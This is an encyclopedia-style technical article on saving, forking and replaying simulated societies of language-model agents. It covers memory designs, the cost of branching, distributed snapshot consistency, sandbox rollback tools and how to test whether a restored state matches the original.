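# Checkpointing, forking and replaying societies of language-model agents

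## What it means to save, fork and replay a simulated society

Checkpointing, forking and replaying are techniques for experimenting on simulated societies whose members are programs built on large language models. A researcher runs a simulation, saves its whole state at some moment, and restarts it from that moment several times, making a change in some of the continuations and not in others. The saved state is called a checkpoint, and the continuations are called branches. Differences between the branches are evidence of what the change did. Much of the appeal is that nobody can restart a real town or market in this way. *SupplyNet* (2026), a teaching tool that simulates supply chains, similarly lets learners click on a past step, change a decision and run the simulation on from there.

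The strength of the evidence depends on how complete the saved state was and how far the branches would have drifted apart anyway. It is harder to tell whether many branches of one run show lasting tendencies of the agents or only what was likely to follow from the history those branches share.

### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that receives text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position the network gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

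$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To sample a reply, the software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. The temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose an agent's reply has reached the words "Tomorrow I will catch", only "less" and "more" have any real chance of coming next, and "less" scores one point higher. The software then picks "less" about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and 62 percent at 2. A temperature of 0 by convention means always taking the highest-scoring token. That removes the deliberate randomness, though two identical requests can still return different text on real servers. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, one different token early in a reply can lead to a different decision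 by the end.

An agent is a model together with software that writes its prompts, stores its experiences and turns its replies into actions. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, described an influential design, which they used for 25 characters in a small simulated town. Each character has a memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain English of what the character has observed. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so before the model chooses an action the software scores every memory and passes on only the best. The score adds up three numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

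- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory
- importance, a rating from 1 to 10 that the model itself produces when the memory enters the list
- relevance, a measure of how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation.

When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software gives the model the latest 100 records and prompts it for general conclusions about the character's life. The software stores these "reflections" in the memory stream with the observations and the character's plans. What the model happened to write on Monday can therefore be part of its input on Tuesday. Words such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand for these steps, and Park and colleagues note that the verbs do not imply genuine agency.

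### What makes a society, and what it costs

Agents form a society when they act on one another and on a shared environment over many rounds, so that each agent's output becomes part of what the others later read. Ten agents that answer separate questionnaires are only a sample. Interaction can change the group in ways that no single reply shows. In the 2023 town, one character started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party, and five of the 12 invited characters came. Over the same period, the proportion of pairs of characters who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

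Later societies are more complex. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts ten agents at a time into a world with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, and dies if it runs out of energy. The agents can vote on proposals, which need 70 percent approval to pass and can add a rule, reallocate shared resources or permanently remove an agent.

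Such runs are expensive because each agent action needs at least one call to the model, and often several. In the 2023 design, even rating a new memory takes a separate call. Simulating the town for two game days cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars and took several days of computing. For their 15-day worlds, Akkil and colleagues chose the cheaper "fast", "flash" and "mini" models over each company's best. They ran each configuration several times, published figures from one representative run of each, and made no statistical claims about how the models rank.

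Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 papers in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that most relied on a single simulation run, which they compared to drawing conclusions from a single case. Older agent-based models, in which each agent follows a few fixed rules, take so little computation that researchers can run them thousands of times. With language models, a researcher may have to choose between rich agents and many runs (*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, 2025).

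The amount of computation a run needs depends on the design. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people leaving an outdoor ceremony, and most rounds finish in about a second. It is this fast because it uses a small model, calls the model only when something changes in an agent's surroundings, and gives agents no long-term memory. Being limited to a few runs is mainly a problem for societies with long histories and large memories, where an early event also has the most time to affect what follows.

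### Parent runs, fork points and branches

Suppose ten agents share a fishery for 200 rounds. In each round, every agent reads the current size of the fish stock, the recent catches and any messages from the others, then chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish breed before the next round. A researcher has saved the state at round 150 and wants to know whether a public warning at that point that the stock is shrinking would increase the share of the original stock left at round 200.

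The original run of 200 rounds is the parent run, and round 150 is the fork point. Each continuation from the checkpoint is a branch. The warning is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change made at the fork. Some branches should receive no warning, to show how much the final stock varies by chance alone.

A hundred branches from this checkpoint all inherit the same first 150 rounds, including any promises, quarrels and overfishing. An independent history starts from round zero and shares no past with any other run. If the agents in the parent run happened to agree on a quota at round 20, every branch begins with that quota in force, whereas in an independent history the agents may never agree on one.

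In return they are much cheaper. A hundred full runs take 100 × 200 = 20,000 rounds. A hundred branches take the 150 rounds of the parent up to the fork and then 50 rounds each:

$$150 + 100 \times 50 = 5{,}150$$

That is about a quarter of the rounds needed for full runs. In general, *n* branches forked at round *F* of an *R*-round run take $F + n(R-F)$ rounds, compared with $nR$ for full runs, so forking earlier saves less. Forking the fishery at round 50 would take 15,050 rounds in total.

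Counting rounds can overstate the savings from branching. If each agent's prompt contains everything that has happened so far, late rounds take more compute than early ones, and every branch has to run the late rounds itself. If the compute for a round grew in proportion to the round's number, the hundred branches would take about 44 percent of the compute of the full runs instead of 26 percent. Software that caps the length of an agent's memory avoids most of this growth. Branching also saves compute outside simulated societies. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes test conversations between an agent and a simulated user that branch from snapshots, so that the model does not have to generate identical opening turns repeatedly.

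### Three things called "replay"

The word "replay" covers three operations that give a researcher very different information.

Playback shows a recorded run again and computes nothing new. Playing back the fishery from round 150 shows the same catches and the same final stock every time. This can help find when the agents began to overfish, but it cannot show what effect a warning would have had, because the agents in the recorded run never received one.

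Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested a common shortcut for predicting what happens when an agent switches from one language model to another partway through a task, which is to use logs of earlier runs. The study concerned single agents repairing software. Gonuguntla made the switches in live runs and compared the results with the predictions. For switches early in the task, between 92 and 97 percent of the later decisions in the log belonged to situations that never arose in the live run. In five cases either the log-based prediction or the live run ended in success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. The models solved very few of the tasks, so this second result rests on little evidence. The mismatch in situations is much better supported, since it was measured across hundreds of branches.

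Prefix replay rebuilds a past state by feeding the recorded actions back into the environment. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for social simulation, creates its branches this way. The program sets up the same population and starting environment as the parent run. For every step before the fork, it looks up what each agent did, applies that action to the environment, and writes it into the agent's memory. It calls the model only from the fork onward. In one example, about how opinions spread, two branches inherit the opening steps of an eight-step parent run, and one of them then receives a media campaign at step 5.

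This works only if the environment responds to the same actions in the same way each time. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the requirement as a formula:

$$Replay(M, E) \Rightarrow hash(S'_n) = hash(S_n)$$

Here *M* is the initial snapshot, *E* is the recorded sequence of events, $S_n$ is the original state after *n* events, and $S'_n$ is the rebuilt state. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, so matching hashes indicate matching states. Replay uses the recorded events in place of the model's replies, so the model does not have to produce the same words again.

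A live re-run starts from a saved state and calls the model again. LangChain's *Use time travel*, a documentation page for LangGraph, a widely used library for building agents, uses "replay" in this sense. Steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results, while later steps, including model calls, run again and may turn out differently. The same page defines a fork as a new branch from a checkpoint with a modified state, which leaves the original history intact. An older guide to the library, LangChain's *Time Travel*, describes replaying as a way to "revisit and reproduce" an agent's past actions, which sounds much closer to playback. A reader who sees "replay" in a paper therefore needs to find out whether the program called the model again, and from which round. In the fishery, a live re-run from round 150 with nothing altered is an unchanged branch, and its final stock will probably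 differ somewhat from the parent's.

### From "what if" to inject, fork and compare

The idea of branching a simulated community is older than the 2023 town. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool for people who design online forums. The designer describes a forum's purpose, its rules and a few typical members, and the language model GPT-3 generates users and conversations for it. The WhatIf function lets the designer pick a comment and see how the conversation would have gone if somebody else had answered, such as a troll or a moderator with a particular message. A second function, Multiverse, reruns the conversation from the chosen comment several times without changing anything, so that the model's randomness produces a range of possible outcomes. It can also regenerate the whole forum.

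In the terms used here, WhatIf creates a branch with an intervention, and Multiverse resamples by continuing several times from the same point with new random draws. Regenerating the whole forum produces something close to an independent history. The saved state was simple because a thread ended after about eight replies and the model needed little more than the text so far, the forum's rules and a description of the next speaker. Park and colleagues presented the results to designers as examples of what could happen and did not claim to predict what would happen.

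The 2023 town had far more to save, including 25 memory streams and the condition of every stove and bed. The code that accompanied *Generative Agents* can save a run to disk. To start a new run, the user names a saved simulation to fork and gives the copy a new name. Forking was thus a routine way to start the program, although the paper's main test of group behaviour followed a two-day run from its beginning.

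Lee, Di Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Inject, Fork, Compare*, turned branching into the main way of working with a simulation. Their demonstration is a toy commodity market with fourteen agents, all run by the model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent has an investment strategy and a portfolio, trades with the others, and also posts and comments on a social feed. The researcher has three operations:

- Inject introduces an outside event at any moment, including a moment that has already passed.
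- Fork copies the state at a chosen time, with all market positions, social posts and pending transactions, and starts an independent branch from the copy.
- Compare puts two branches side by side, with prices, posts and trades on a timeline and the agents' stated reasons for each trade.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate these operations by forking a stable market. One branch receives the news "Major Oil Pipeline Explosion in Middle East", the other "OPEC Announces Surprise Production Increase". The first event threatens oil supply and the second increases it, so the market should move in opposite directions in the two branches. The researchers write that forking ensures that differences between the branches "stem solely" from the events, but fresh random draws in each branch can also cause differences. They present a way of interacting with simulations and report no measured effect of either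 event.

By 2026 people outside research were using the technique. Li and colleagues gave their evacuation simulator to five emergency planners at a university, who could return to any past moment and branch from it. Working individually, the planners created 14 simulations and made 259 interventions, such as moving police, adding obstacles and rewording announcements. They forked a run three times, typically after questioning the simulated people about behaviour that had surprised them.

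## What a checkpoint has to contain

To fork the fishery at round 150, the program has to load a file and continue as if it had never stopped. The file therefore has to contain everything that affects round 151. That includes the size of the fish stock, but also things that are easier to forget, such as an unread message or the number of rounds left in a fishing ban.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) divides the state of a single agent's run into three parts: the environment, the process state (such as open files and random number streams), and the visible history, which is the part of the past that the agent can read. A society has all three, plus messages in transit between agents and a record of whose turn it is.

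### The parts of the state

An ordinary call to a language model carries nothing over from earlier calls, so an agent has access to the past only through its prompt. The checkpoint therefore needs each agent's instructions and message history as the software would send them. Suppose an agent promised at round 140 to catch less, and the restored prompt lacks that message. The other agents may then accuse it of breaking a promise it can no longer read. A full log of the run may not be enough, because many programs shorten old messages before each call. WhatIf, the evacuation simulator, cuts histories to a fixed window. The checkpoint must contain either the shortened history or the full log and the exact rule for shortening it.

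A checkpoint of the 2023 town needs each memory's text and last retrieval time, as well as the running total of importance that triggers reflections. A memory that the software has not retrieved for 48 game hours has a recency of $0.995^{48} \approx 0.79$ before rescaling. If restoring the run resets the retrieval time, its recency returns to 1, and this memory may push another out of the prompt.

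Memory search also relies on an index, which stores the meaning of each memory as a list of numbers. Rebuilding the index with a newer model can cause the same situation to bring up different memories. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) accordingly lists the identity of the index as part of a snapshot, along with the state of the simulator and tools.

The environment is everything the agents' actions can change, and some of it may be stored in unexpected places. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studies AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps for testing agents. When an agent logs out, AppWorld adds its login token to a list of cancelled tokens. That list is in the running program's memory, not the database, so restoring a checkpoint of the database alone would make cancelled tokens valid again.

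A message that has been sent but not yet read may exist only in a queue. If the checkpoint omits the queue, an offer to share the catch is lost, and the sender may treat the silence as a refusal. When agents act one after another, the checkpoint also has to record who has already acted. Otherwise, an agent may fish twice in the same round or miss its turn.

Timers and counters rarely appear in a transcript. WhatIf counts how long each simulated person has spent near a hazard. In a chlorine leak, deaths can begin after 5 or 30 minutes of exposure, which is 120 or 720 rounds at 2.5 seconds per round. Under the shorter limit, someone exposed for 100 rounds has 20 left, but would have 120 if the count restarted at zero after a restore. WhatIf also gives a group at most three rounds to discuss where to go, then imposes a destination. Resetting that counter would make groups talk for longer and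 leave later.

Simulation software takes its random numbers from a generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. A checkpoint must save the generator's position in that sequence as well as the seed, because a program that has used 4,000 numbers must continue with number 4,001. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that runs restored from identical snapshots could depart from the original when this position was missing. In one of Liu and Lu's tests, the position determined which password-reset code AppWorld created next. In a simulated fishery, it might determine how many fish survive the breeding season.

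When agents start programs and edit files in a live computer system, the state includes the memory of every running program. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why files and memory have to be restored together. If a system rolls back only the files, the running program still holds the contents of files that are no longer on disk. If it restores only the program, the program resumes work on files that later actions have changed.

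The checkpoint also needs the exact version of each agent's model and the sampling settings, since a different temperature can change what an agent does even when the prompt is the same. It needs the simulation's code and prompt templates for the same reason. To restore a run, WhatIf recreates its 12,278 people from stored persona and prompt files, then overwrites them with the saved data. An edit to one of those files between saving and restoring could therefore affect every branch.

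### Why a society is harder to save than one agent

A program with one agent can save its state between two actions, when nothing else is happening. If ten agents act at different times, there may be no such moment. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models agents that read a shared memory and then spend some time generating their planned changes. A snapshot during that time captures an agent that has read the fish stock but has not yet acted on it, while the provider's server is still generating the agent's reply. After a restore, DeltaBox sends an unfinished request again, and the new reply may differ from the old one.

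Even when every agent's record is complete, the records may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the fishery has a single permit for night fishing, agent A sends it to agent B in a message, and the program saves the two agents a few seconds apart.

- If it saves A before the permit leaves and B after the permit arrives, the checkpoint contains two permits. B's history includes a message that A, according to its own saved state, never sent.
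- If it saves A after the permit leaves and B before the permit arrives, and does not save the message in between, the checkpoint contains no permit at all.

The computer scientists Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), introduced the problem with a similar example, a single token that passes between two processes. Let *n* be the number of messages to B that A's saved state counts as sent, and *m* the number from A that B's saved state counts as received. A consistent snapshot requires

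$$m \le n$$

and must also contain messages *m* + 1 to *n*, which are still on their way. The first faulty checkpoint has *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, which breaks the rule. The second has *n* = 1 and *m* = 0, which would be fine if the checkpoint included the message. The same conditions apply to every pair of agents, in both directions.

Chandy and Lamport's method produces a consistent snapshot without stopping the system or using a shared clock. It assumes that messages between two processes arrive in the order sent and that none are lost. A process saves its own state and then sends a special message, the marker, to every process it writes to, before it sends anything else. What B does when a marker arrives from A depends on whether B has already saved its state:

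- If it has not, B saves its state at once and records that no messages from A are on their way.
- If it has, B records the messages that arrived from A after that save and before the marker.

In the permit example, A might save its state while it still holds the permit, then send the marker, then the permit. The marker reaches B first, so B saves its state before the permit arrives, and the checkpoint contains exactly one permit.

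The combined state may not have existed at any one moment. Suppose A saves its state, sends the marker and then makes B an offer. B then makes A an offer before the marker arrives. The checkpoint contains B's offer but not A's, even though A made its offer first. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could still have passed through this state on its way from its actual state when saving began to its actual state when saving ended. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the snapshot as part of "a consistent reordering of the real schedule".

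That is good enough for restarting after a crash, but less so for a researcher who wants branches to start from an actual moment of the parent run. When the program calls A's model again from this checkpoint, A may not make the offer it made in the parent.

When machines save their states separately, the latest checkpoints may not form a consistent whole, according to *A cooperative partial snapshot algorithm for checkpoint-rollback recovery* (2021). Each machine then has to keep several old checkpoints, and the system needs a way to find a set that matches. The same problem arises if each agent saves its own state whenever it is convenient.

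Simulations have an easier solution, because the researcher controls the clock. *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) notes that an exact snapshot is possible when all agents share a clock, and that saving every few rounds is a natural way to take one. In the fishery, the program can wait until all ten agents have acted and the fish have bred, then save before any agent reads the new stock. No model call is running at that point, but the file still has to include messages due for delivery in round 151.

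Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building programs with several agents, saves a checkpoint at the end of each "superstep", when every component has finished. The checkpoint includes pending messages, pending requests and shared data. The framework does not automatically save what a custom component keeps in its own variables. One example in the documentation is a component that keeps a list of the messages it has received. Unless the developer writes code to save and reload the list, it will be empty when a new run starts from the checkpoint.

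Saving between rounds restricts where a researcher can fork. To change the third message of a round, the researcher has to go back to the start of the round and replay the first two messages from the recording. Rounds also affect how the agents interact, since a fast agent cannot reply twice while a slow one is still working on its first answer.

### Four designs and what they cost

After each round, WhatIf writes two records to a database. One is a coarse snapshot of people's positions, decisions and group messages, along with the current exits, obstacles and threats. The other holds what the program needs to resume the run exactly, including prompt histories, destinations and exposure counters. A default run of 150 rounds can therefore produce about 1.8 million saved entries for individual people.

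The program also keeps its map of walkable areas and its list of exits in variables that all simulations in the same process share, so Li and colleagues save and restore these whenever the program switches between runs. Without that step, people in one branch could head for an exit that a user had added in another. Li and colleagues do not list the states of the random number generators among the saved fields. The part of WhatIf that moves people and hazards uses random numbers, for example to place lightning strikes and to determine whether someone follows a coordinator, so two branches from the same round can differ even if the language model returns identical replies.

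RippleCP is a research tool for single agents that repair software. Its checkpoint is a compressed archive of the agent's working files and transcript, without any running programs or tool sessions. After a restore, an agent that had started a test server would have to start it again. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) found that creating a checkpoint took 4.38 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.69 seconds. The archives averaged 13.94 MB.

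They also measured how much time a checkpoint saved after a crash. The first checkpoint in a task saved 100 seconds. A second one, a step later, saved no measurable additional time, although it preserved almost 42 seconds of work. Restarted agents worked out the solution afresh instead of repeating their old steps, and this took about as long from either checkpoint. These tasks had only three or four steps, and most of the work was in the first. The result also concerns recovery, where any route to a solution will do, whereas a researcher who forks a society needs the state at one particular round and may not know which round until the run is over.

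*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead duplicates a running container, which is an isolated set of programs with its own files. The duplicate includes the programs' memory and the network connections between them. The copies share each block of memory until one of them changes it, at which point that copy gets its own version. In tests on a chip-design program, a copy was ready in 1.03 seconds for one design, while saving the session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 3.01 and 185.7 seconds.

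Sharing saves less memory as the branches diverge. Six copies of the larger session took up 14.0 GB at first, compared with 50.1 GB for six separate sessions. After each copy had run some checks and edits, the copies took up 40.9 GB, compared with 62.4 GB for separate sessions, so the saving had fallen from 72 to 34 percent. Guo and colleagues ran these tests without a language model, so the times exclude waiting for replies.

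DeltaBox also copies running programs, and pairs each copy with the matching version of the files. It stores only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the program's memory and about 0.005 percent of the files. They compared several methods on this kind of work:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
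|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then re-run past actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
| CubeSandbox (copies a whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (copies a whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. The fastest restores need a frozen copy of the program in memory, and without one a restore takes 9.29 milliseconds. When DeltaBox kept all the frozen copies in one test, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints until the researchers turned on limits. DeltaBox covers only the files in the task's folder. If an agent writes a file elsewhere in the sandbox, the file stays there after a rollback, and every branch can read it.

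For a society whose agents only exchange text, a database like WhatIf's is probably the better choice. The researcher can open a single agent's history and edit it, which is hard to do in a raw copy of memory. Live copying is better when agents run real programs. It also captures details nobody thought to list, such as the state of a random number generator in the program's memory. But if each agent has its own sandbox and the system copies them one at a time, the permit problem returns.

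### What the researcher's software cannot save

A rollback in DeltaBox changes nothing outside the sandbox, so any email an agent has sent or entry it has written to another organisation's database remains. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat a download but can undo a remote change only with the remote service's help. The alternative is to delay such actions until it is clear that the branch will be kept. Branches that share a live service can also interfere with one another through it. For studies of physical places, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* has researchers build a digital representation of what they observed and fork that, so anything they missed is missing from every branch.

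When a company hosts the model, the researcher also can't access its servers. Some services keep earlier conversation or reasoning on the server and give the researcher only a reference to it, so a checkpoint containing that reference works only as long as the provider keeps the content. The researcher may not control the random draws either. The agent software that Akewar and Ranjan used had no setting for the model's sampling seed, so they ran each comparison two or three times.

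## Restoring a saved state and testing whether it is the same state

To start a branch at round 150 of the fishery, the software has to restore the society as it was at that round. It can load a snapshot of the state from a file, or it can use prefix replay, which feeds in the recorded actions from round zero.

If the programmer forgot to save something, a snapshot restores the society without it. Prefix replay can regenerate what was missed, but only if the environment responds to the recorded actions exactly as it did the first time. Prefix replay also takes longer when the fork comes later in the run.

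Li and colleagues describe how WhatIf, the evacuation simulator, loads snapshots. When a user forks a run, the program creates a new record that points to the parent run, copies the parent's snapshots and interventions up to the chosen round, and restores the exact runtime state if it has one for that round. The user can also play back the saved round as a frozen recap.

### Prefix replay in SocioVerse2

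SocioVerse2 uses prefix replay, so it applies the parent's recorded actions up to the fork and calls the model only after that. Zhang and colleagues start each branch from the parent's configuration files and random seed so that the rebuilt past matches the parent's. At each replayed step, the program activates the events and broadcasts the parent had scheduled, then applies the agents' actions and labels them "replay" in the branch's record.

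The program also refills each agent's memory from these actions. This is easy because the memory is just a window of the agent's own latest actions, eight steps long by default. At step 20 the window holds the agent's actions from steps 12 to 19, all of which are in the parent's record. The 2023 town would be harder to replay, because the record would also have to include the characters' reflections and the times when the software retrieved each memory.

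Whether the environment comes back exactly depends on its update rule. Zhang and colleagues write the rule as

$$E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t)$$

where $E_t$ is the environment at step *t*, $B_t$ is the set of all agents' actions at that step, and *g* is the rule. The parent and the branch have the same $E_0$. If *g* always gives the same result for the same inputs, the recorded $B_0$ produces the same $E_1$, the recorded $B_1$ then produces the same $E_2$, and so on up to the fork.

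One study simulates households in Chicago that decide whether to move to another neighbourhood. In one step, 93 households chose to move and 37 succeeded. If a fixed rule decides which moves succeed, the recorded choices are enough to reproduce the result. If the program picks them at random, the replay also needs the same random numbers. A single different move would change the neighbourhoods that households observe at the next step, and from then on the replay would apply decisions that the agents had made in response to different conditions.

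Zhang and colleagues write that the replayed rows match the parent's exactly and that only the intervention causes later differences between branches. The first claim follows from the design as long as the condition on *g* holds. The second leaves out chance as another possible cause, as does the similar claim Lee and colleagues make about their toy market.

### Replaying the model's replies

SocioVerse2 applies old actions without rerunning the agents' decision-making. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that restarts the agent software itself. Whenever an agent calls the model or a tool before the fork, SymTrace intercepts the call and returns the recorded result, so the software can rebuild its internal variables as it did in the original run.

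SymTrace checks the replay by comparing each request's content and position in the run with the record, and it stops at the first mismatch. A request to the model contains the agent's prompt, so a match is good evidence that the replay has rebuilt the agent's visible history correctly.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar system that finds each recorded reply by a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. Identical requests can receive different replies, and the hash cannot tell them apart, which is a reason to check each request's position as well. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which results come from the record and which parts run live with new code. In Chawla and Koul's tests on six recorded failures, which used a simulated model, a full replay made no model calls and gave identical results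 20 times in a row.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. Every rebuilt step passed a hash check. When the agents continued live from the point of failure, they failed in the same way in 80.78 percent of attempts, compared with 67.97 percent when they restarted the whole task. Another language model judged whether two failures were the same. The gap between the two rates grew with the number of steps SymTrace reused, from 9.8 percentage points for two or three steps to 25.7 for nine or more.

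So replaying a run's history exactly made a similar continuation more likely, but far from certain. In one case, the original run had received a normal answer from Wikipedia, while the replayed run got an error for sending too many requests. Luan and colleagues therefore guarantee only the replayed part, and only if the agent software behaves the same way when it receives the same results and somebody resets or isolates any outside systems that matter.

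### Actions that happen twice

After restoring a checkpoint, LangGraph keeps the results of the steps before it and runs the later steps again. According to LangChain, the repeated steps include model calls, requests to outside services and pauses for human input. If an agent is a smaller graph inside a larger one, LangGraph by default saves a single checkpoint for the agent's whole turn, so a researcher can fork before the turn but not in the middle of it.

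Repeating a step is harmless inside a simulation but can do damage outside it. If an agent sends a real email just after the fork point, a hundred branches may send a hundred emails. Prefix replay is riskier when it carries out the recorded actions again, because every branch then repeats everything the agents have done since round zero. SymTrace avoids this by returning the recorded results of earlier tool calls.

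Online services often detect repeated requests and ignore them. This works poorly with language-model agents because a restored agent tends to word its request slightly differently. In the experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026), these differences let repeated requests get past duplicate detection. *ACRFence* proposes having another language model compare the meaning of the new request with earlier ones before any irreversible action.

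*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends recording irreversible effects and replaying them from the record instead of requesting them again. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers had any way to roll back. A recorded result doesn't help if the branch does something new, such as ordering a different product, so the researcher then needs a simulated service. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses only simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

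### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Matching hashes for the saved and restored states show that nothing in the file has changed, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that this is not enough to test a restore.

The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, and added custom software to save and restore it. Instead of a language model, a fixed program that knew the right answers made every decision. It repeated any tool call that failed, up to ten attempts per slot. Any difference between two runs therefore had to come from the environment.

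With tool failures switched off, five copies restored from each snapshot matched in all 144 tests. The hash check also caught all 45 errors that the researchers planted in single fields. They then made tools fail at random, in 5 or 20 percent of calls, and restored 24 states. The five copies of each state still had identical hashes when they started, but they went on to behave differently from one another in 17 of the 24 states at the 5 percent failure rate and in 22 at the 20 percent rate.

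The environment used a random number generator to decide which calls failed, and the snapshot did not include the generator's position. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave each state its own seed and compared every continuation with the live run, meaning the original run that had never stopped:

| How the run reached the state | States that differed from the live run, 5% failures | States that differed from the live run, 20% failures |
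|---|---|---|
| Fresh run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Prefix replay | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot loaded into a newly seeded program | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot with the generator's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Once the five copies of each state shared a seed, they agreed with one another in all 24 states at both failure rates. But they differed from the live run in 9 states at one failure rate and 20 at the other, because each copy restarted the sequence of random numbers. If the live run had used 40 random numbers before the snapshot, it would continue with number 41, while every copy would start again at number 1. Fixing the seed made this error harder to see, since a researcher who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the restore was perfect. Comparing them with the live run, or with a state rebuilt by prefix replay, reveals the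 error.

Prefix replay worked here because it called the tools again and so drew the same 40 random numbers. A replay that reuses recorded tool results might not work if the draws happen inside the tools, because it could reach the fork with the right history but with the generator at the wrong point in its sequence.

The nine mismatches at the lower failure rate understate the problem, since two runs can also agree by luck. If each call fails with probability *r* and the program retries until it succeeds, two runs with unrelated random numbers have the same number of failures on one slot with probability

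$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left[r^k(1-r)\right]^2 = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

Without the limit of ten attempts, runs with seven slots left to fill would match completely about 50 percent of the time at a failure rate of 5 percent, and 6 percent of the time at 20 percent. For the actual lengths of their runs, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated random numbers would cause differences in 45 and 84 percent of states. The restored copies differed from the live run in 38 and 83 percent of states, about as often as if they had used unrelated numbers.

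None of this affected the final scores, which were the same in every state and under every method, because the program always retried until it got the right answer. A few extra failures could matter in a society, where a failed call becomes part of an agent's history and the agent may give up, complain to others or change its plan. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a model does.

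The researchers state other limits too. The 24 states were chosen combinations of task type, number of slots and stage of the task, not a random sample. Even in a random sample of 24 states, finding no differences would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. Saving the generator's position fixed this particular test but did not prove that nothing else was missing. The researchers added the per-state seeds and the comparison of seeded copies after seeing their first seeded results, and decided only later to treat the per-state seeds as the main analysis.

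A smaller test in AppWorld, the simulated phone and web apps, revealed a different fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a snapshot by copying the saved database files back into place, but the running program kept using the databases already in memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored state's hash with the saved one. When they cleared the in-memory databases before restoring, all 25 restored copies matched.

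### What has to match

A restored run can match the original in some respects and differ in others, so the result of a test depends on what the researcher compares. Liu and Lu measured how much this matters by re-running the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld tasks. They did so once with the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, and once with the random number generator reset before every action. A task counted as reproduced only if it matched the record in two separate attempts:

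| What had to match the record | Reconstructed settings | Generator reset before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens, whose expiry times differed between runs. In 25 tasks the reconstructed settings produced different token text. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue despite the difference, 24 of those tasks ended with the right database and test result, and the other timed out. Ignoring the difference would be less safe with a live agent, which might react to it. In four other tasks the printed output and the test result matched, but the phone app's data did not.

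Even the strictest of these tests failed to detect a difference that affected what a later program could do. One task passed the test under both settings, although its 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens with the reconstructed settings and the same token every time with the reset generator. Liu and Lu then ran a short program in both restored states. It logged out, which cancels the current token, and tried to change playlist data with the first token. The change succeeded in the state with 20 different tokens, because the first was still valid. AppWorld refused the change in the other state, because logging out had cancelled the only token.

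### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original run under a fixed test procedure. The researcher decides beforehand what rate is good enough. The certificate applies only to that procedure, since a different series of actions may depend on state that the test never used.

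They distinguish two standards. The first, exact agreement, requires the restored run to repeat the original step by step when both use the same decision rule and random numbers. Claims about individual paths require this standard, for example the claim that the warning in the fishery led one particular agent to fish less at round 153. Exact agreement may be impossible when a company hosts the model, because the same request can produce different replies.

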